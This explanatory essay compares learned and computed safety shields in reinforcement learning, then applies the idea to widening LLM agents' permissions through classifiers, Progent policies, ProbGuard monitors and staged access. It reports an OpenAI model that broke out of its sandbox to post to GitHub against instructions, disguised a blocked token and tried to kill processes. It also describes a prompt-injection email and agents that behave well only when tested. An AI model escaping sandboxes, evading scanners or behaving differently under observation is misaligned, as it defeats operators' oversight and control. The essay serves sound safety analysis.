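Two later methods are called shields, although neither is computed from a known model. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) applies one to Atari games, where the agent sees only the screen. It builds on the other, latent shielding, from *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021). Latent shielding learns the abstraction that an engineer has to supply for a classical shield.

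The agent trains a world model called DreamerV3. This compresses the screen and recent history into a latent state, a list of numbers, and predicts how that state will change. Experts supply labels that indicate which game states are violations, and the model learns to predict these as well. Before each action, the shield then does the following:

1. It simulates 512 futures of 15 steps each, which begin with the proposed action and continue with the task policy.
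2. It adds a safety critic's estimate at the end of each future, to cover 30 steps in total.
3. It allows the action if at least 99% of the futures contain no violation. Otherwise, a learned safe policy acts.

The nominal limit is a 10% risk over those 30 steps. The shield requires 99% rather than 90% to leave 9 percentage points for errors in the estimate. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that this margin is enough if the sample is large enough and the model's next-state probabilities are off by at most 0.3 percentage points in total in every state. With 512 samples, the theorem gives only about 75% confidence in a single check.

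The model's error is hard to check on Atari. For a small MDP with a table of counts, the paper calculates how many visits would guarantee a given level of error. In a grid with four actions and four possible next states, the formula gives about 11.5 million visits to each relevant state-action pair at 95% confidence. The bound is loose, but it shows how far the theorem is from the conditions in the experiments.

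The experiments counted violations over 10 million steps in five games. The comparison included DreamerV3 without a shield, DreamerV3 with an adaptive penalty for violations, and two learners without a world model, IQN and Rainbow.

| Game | No shield | Learned shield | Penalty | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 24,462 | 24,019 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 | 188,363 | did not converge |
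| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 | 129,012 | 108,000 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 | 284,909 | 612,762 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 | 53,516 | 67,101 |

The shield reduced DreamerV3's violations by between 21% (in Enduro, a driving game) and 97% (in Kung-Fu Master) without lowering its reward. In Seaquest, the best score rose from 4,860 to 145,550, probably because a submarine that survives longer can score more. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be chance. The shielded agent still had more than 10,000 violations in every game, which is acceptable only in simulation. Goodall and Belardinelli write that there are "few guarantees during early stage training" because the agent has to learn every component from scratch.

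### Separating safe from unsafe features

The second method is ADVICE, which Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024) describe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*. It is a post-shield for continuous states and actions, and it doesn't simulate the future. It uses a contrastive autoencoder to distinguish safe from unsafe features of state-action pairs. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Contrastive training arranges those numbers so that examples with the same label lie close together and those with different labels lie far apart.

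*Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) uses the same principle. It labels each observation by whether the next state turned out to be safe. One part of the training loss pushes safe and unsafe observations at least a set distance apart, and another penalises reconstruction errors.

Suppose the robot's camera images from just before a fall form one cluster and images from safe steps form another. A shield can then block any proposed action whose compressed form is closer to the first cluster. It might classify a new wet ledge as dangerous because the ledge resembles earlier ones. But if all falls so far have been on wet ledges, a dry ledge with loose stones could end up in the safe cluster.

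ADVICE also adapts how strict it is during training by adjusting a threshold. This can correct a shield that is generally too strict or too lenient, but not easily one that puts the loose stones in the wrong cluster, because a threshold strict enough to block them would also block many safe actions.

### A critic that misses 2% of dangerous actions

Suppose a critic fails to flag 2% of dangerous actions, and the agent proposes 1,000 of them over a training run. If the misses are independent, the critic lets through 20 on average, and usually between 12 and 29. The chance that it catches all 1,000 is about 2 in a billion. If each missed action has a 40% chance of causing a fall, the run will have eight falls on average.

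For a 95% chance of catching all 1,000 dangerous actions, the miss rate would have to be about 0.005%. Showing this at 95% confidence would take a test on about 58,000 dangerous actions with no misses. Showing a miss rate below 2% takes only 149, but even these have to be collected.

The real number of misses could be much higher, because a learning agent doesn't propose actions at random. Suppose the 1,000 dangerous proposals were originally spread evenly over 50 places, and the critic misses the danger in one of them. The agent loses reward at the other 49 because the recovery policy interrupts it, but it may earn a high reward at the missed place whenever it doesn't fall, so it returns there. If half its dangerous proposals end up there, the critic misses 500. Updating the critic after each fall should stop this well before the misses reach 500, which is a good reason to keep training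 the critic while the agent learns.

A robust shield blocks all 1,000 proposals if its intervals contain the true probabilities, each proposal has a risk above the limit, and a safer action is available. At 95% confidence, up to 5% of shields may have an interval that misses the true probability, and those shields could let the same dangerous action through repeatedly. With the critic, every run is likely to have a few accidents, whereas with the shield, most runs are likely to have none and a few may have many.

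### When to use which

The strongest argument for learned critics is that many tasks have no alternative. Goodall and Belardinelli couldn't include a classical shield in their comparison because it would have been too unwieldy for the Atari games. A critic needs only a signal of when a violation has occurred, though on a real machine this signal may be uncertain. For the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues had to train another network to detect collisions.

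However, a simulated environment doesn't always require a learned critic. The Python library by Pranger and Könighofer generates the model for a grid world with a single function call, and the user doesn't have to write or inspect it.

Recent work also computes safe sets from data, which narrows the gap between the two approaches. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) does this for a modified version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. With one learning algorithm, a shield based on the computed set increased the number of training runs with no unsafe steps from 9 to 30 out of 30, and the number that reached the goal from 23 to 28. A second algorithm reached the goal somewhat less often with the shield. Even with all 30 runs safe, the true rate of safe runs could be as low as 88%, at 95% confidence.

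Learned shields are adopting ideas from computed ones. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a critic's estimate of future cost with the agent's remaining budget. It freezes its networks after training, so any errors left in the critic would persist in use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) trains critics for whole options, which are skills that last several steps, and tests both tables and neural networks as critics.

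Neither the Mountain Car experiment nor the work of Brorholt and colleagues shows how a learned critic would do on the same task. A fair test would use an environment small enough to compute a shield for, give both methods the same data, and count every violation, including those that occur while collecting the data.

Until somebody runs such a test, the best guide is probably how much harm a violation would do. In a simulator, a learned critic is a reasonable first choice, since failures there waste only computing time. On a real machine, an engineer can use a coarse computed shield to block any action that could cause irreparable damage, and a critic to choose among the remaining actions. If the critic rejects all of them, the agent takes the allowed action with the lowest predicted risk. The critic can then make the agent more cautious but can't make it take an action the shield blocks,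 so the shield's guarantee holds from the first step, before the critic has learned anything.

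## Widening an AI agent's permissions as evidence accumulates

Some software companies already combine fixed rules with a learned classifier to restrict their AI agents. These agents are large language models that act through tool calls, which are requests to read a file, run a command or send an email. An agent that may only read files does little damage, but it also gets little done. Its operators want to permit more as they learn how it behaves, but much of what they need to learn is how it would use permissions it doesn't have yet.

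### How agents get their permissions

Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, uses most of the common mechanisms for controlling permissions. An allow-list specifies the calls the agent may make without asking, such as reading files. For other calls, an approval prompt shows the user the command and waits for a yes or no. A sandbox cuts the agent off from the network or the rest of the machine.

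Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a further option, in which a second language model approves or blocks the agent's tool calls in the user's place. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without this model's approval, because reading changes nothing and users can review the edits. Every other call needs approval unless a narrow rule allows it. After three blocked calls in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person.

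In staged access, a company gives a new agent a few tools and releases it to a few users, watches what happens, and then adds more tools and users over a period of months. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy instead of letting it grow with the agent's capability.

### The analogy with a shield

Suppose an agent is allowed to read a company's code and propose changes, but has to ask before it deletes a branch (a separate line of work on the code). The operators are considering removing that requirement.

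| Shielded robot | AI agent | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | Tool calls the agent may make without asking | Reading and proposing, but not deleting |
| Transition counts | Logged runs, with harmful outcomes marked | 300 runs in which nobody lost any work |
| Resynthesis | A policy review that changes the permissions | A monthly meeting about the deletion rule |
| Backup policy | A human approver | An engineer who answers each deletion prompt |
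| Transition graph | Limits that make some outcomes impossible | A password that doesn't work on the main branch |

The AI agent's operators can learn from the actions they block, which the robot's operators cannot. If the agent proposes to delete a branch, an engineer can check whether anyone still needs it, but the robot's proposal to take the shortcut is no evidence of whether it would fall. The agent's operators can therefore gather evidence for widening a permission while it is still closed, whereas a robust shield's block stays in place for lack of evidence. This works only if the engineer judges the proposals correctly and the agent proposes what it would do if nobody were checking.

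An allow-list is also cruder than a shield because it checks each call by itself and doesn't look ahead.

### Permissions that narrow automatically

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) makes permissions programmable. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a tool depending on their arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

In the Progent example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list it finds includes sending the user a summary of recent emails on Slack, so a language model proposes new rules that add the necessary tools. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes a narrower rule that allows messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. Progent blocks this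 because no rule allows it.

The attacker's text might also trick the language model into proposing a rule that allows the forwarding. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can hold together, to find out whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones didn't. If they don't, they take effect at once, but otherwise they need approval. Similarly, an adaptive shield can block an action right after an accident but unblock actions only on a schedule.

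Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks as without it. In both tests the approver accepted every request for wider permissions, so the results don't depend on careful approval. The initial rules alone cut the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%, which suggests that most of the protection comes from starting with narrow permissions. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every widening, no attack succeeded. The reviewer had few decisions to make, because only 6% of updates widened the permissions.

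Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as one that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write by hand.

Progent widens an agent's permissions when a task requires it, regardless of the agent's track record. It has counterparts to the shield and resynthesis, but not to the transition counts.

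### A model learned from an agent's runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), previously called Pro2Guard, does use counts. It learns a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each next state but, unlike an MDP, doesn't distinguish between actions. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. During a task, the monitor looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state, and intervenes if this is below a threshold.

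One test used a GPT-4o-mini agent doing simulated household tasks, with 30 recorded runs per task to learn the chain. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

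The strictest setting prevented most unsafe runs but also most of the work. Warning the agent was safer and more productive than stopping it at a threshold of 0.5.

The other test used a driving simulator whose software contains no language model. The monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3, it warned 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run.

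Thirty runs are far too few for a guarantee. Wang and colleagues calculate that estimating the probability of staying safe to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. They chose thirty to test whether the monitor is useful with realistic amounts of data. They don't update the chain once the agent is in use, so ProbGuard learns from counts but has no resynthesis.

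### Testing the human approver

Engineers can test a backup policy by triggering it on purpose, and Anthropic has done this with human approvers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the agent for programming. Partway through, each tester saw an approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

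The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the miss rate is about 8% to 30%.

Ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. Some of those rejections are probably unrelated to safety. Even so, people seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones, which favours occasional policy reviews over constant prompts.

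Users also widen permissions themselves. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40%. Users also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, rising from 5% of its turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

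Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the only cause. Anthropic concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than users give them.

These users don't set an allowed risk or count failures. The trend may also be partly due to users dropping out, because people who had bad early experiences are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

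### What 300 clean runs show

Operators who do count can calculate a bound on the failure rate. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is (1 − p)^300. This is below 5% if p is more than

1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

If an agent completes 300 runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%, provided that the runs are independent and resemble future ones. If one run fails, the same bound requires 473 runs in total. A 1% failure rate would mean about 100 failures in the next 10,000 runs. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

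Operators also have to decide in advance when to stop counting. If they restart the count after every failure and widen the permissions after 300 clean runs in a row, an agent that fails in 1.5% of runs will qualify after about 6,100 runs on average. A confidence sequence with a uniform prior avoids this problem, but it needs 984 clean runs from the start.

A run also counts as clean if nobody notices the failure. A leaked password, unlike a deleted database, may go unnoticed for months. The testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers noticed failures at the same rate, 300 apparently clean runs would only put an upper bound of about 7.3% on the true failure rate.

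### A new model resets the count

In an MDP, the probability of falling on the shortcut is a property of the environment, so the counts stay valid when the robot changes its policy. An AI agent's failure rate per run depends on both the agent and its environment. Replacing the underlying model creates a different agent, so the operators should then start counting again.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company made available to some of its staff. Earlier models had stopped when their sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, the model had instructions to post results only to Slack, but the instructions of a public benchmark called for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then made the submission. Clean runs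 with the earlier models would not have revealed this weakness, however many there were, because those models gave up too soon to find it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked its access token, it disguised the token and continued. OpenAI concludes that steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would approve. A larger allow-list would not help with this.

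OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the incidents into new evaluations, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. It also gave users better tools for inspecting sessions. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity.

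One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. It did no harm because it timed out. Operators who recorded only outcomes would have counted this run as safe, so operators should also record attempts.

OpenAI restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. OpenAI doesn't state how many sessions that period covers, so outsiders can't calculate a bound. The replay was also an easy test because the safeguards were designed in response to the same incidents.

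Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic's classifier a harder test. Apollo showed Anthropic attacks that the classifier had missed. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved version caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the original had caught.

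### Other ways the count can mislead

The tasks can change while the model stays the same. Suppose 290 of the 300 clean runs were small bug fixes and ten were database migrations. For migrations alone, ten clean runs give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. If the operators widen the agent's permissions and staff start giving it mostly migrations, the 1% bound from the full 300 runs no longer applies. This shift becomes more likely as the agent succeeds, because people tend to give harder tasks to an agent they trust.

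Failures may also be correlated. If the 300 runs took place in ten repositories, and failures depend mainly on something in the repository, such as a misleading instruction file, the operators have closer to ten independent observations than 300. Future failures can be correlated too. If 1,000 copies of an agent each have an independent 1% risk of failure, about ten will fail, and rarely more than 20. If one flaw affects them all in the same way, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail at once. The average number of failures is ten in both cases, but a company that can repair ten failures a day may not survive 1,000 at once.

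Some failures are irreversible. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. If the operators can tolerate only a one-in-a-million risk per run of losing a production database, they need about 3 million clean runs to show that the agent meets that limit. It would be more practical to keep the database password away from the agent.

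Finally, an agent might recognise a test and behave differently in it. If it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 300 clean test runs are compatible with any failure rate in real use. As with the harmless and the deadly shortcut, more test runs of the same kind can't settle the question. Runs from monitored real use are better evidence, unless the agent also behaves differently when it detects the monitoring.

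### How far to rely on the analogy

The case for staged permissions doesn't depend on the 1% figure. OpenAI's existing evaluations missed failures that later appeared in use, but because access was limited and monitored, the company could find them and pause the model before more people depended on it. The main alternative, asking a person to approve every action, wears out the people reviewing them, and many have already given up on it. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Wider permissions for low-risk actions would give these users fewer prompts and more reason to read them.

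The argument against the analogy is that it makes these permissions seem more certain than they are. A shield's guarantee holds only if every possible outcome is listed and the probabilities stay the same. No such list exists for an agent that can run any command. A sandbox is supposed to rule out some outcomes, but OpenAI's model reached one that its sandbox should have prevented.

The agent may also never accumulate enough runs. If a company replaces its model every two months and gives the agent 100 migrations a month, the count resets to zero after 200 runs and never reaches 300. A manager who wants to widen the permissions anyway will be tempted to include runs from the previous model. Roderick and colleagues' method would allow evidence to carry over between two similar actions if somebody could bound the difference between them, but nobody has such a bound for two versions of a language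 model.

The objections apply mainly to evidence about the agent's behaviour. Limits that hold whatever the agent does can stay in place when the model changes, although operators should test them again with each more capable model. In the example, the company could keep a copy of every deleted branch for 30 days on a system that the agent cannot reach. A wrong deletion would then take an hour's work to fix, and after 300 correct proposals the company could reasonably let the agent delete branches without asking, though a new model should have to ask again.
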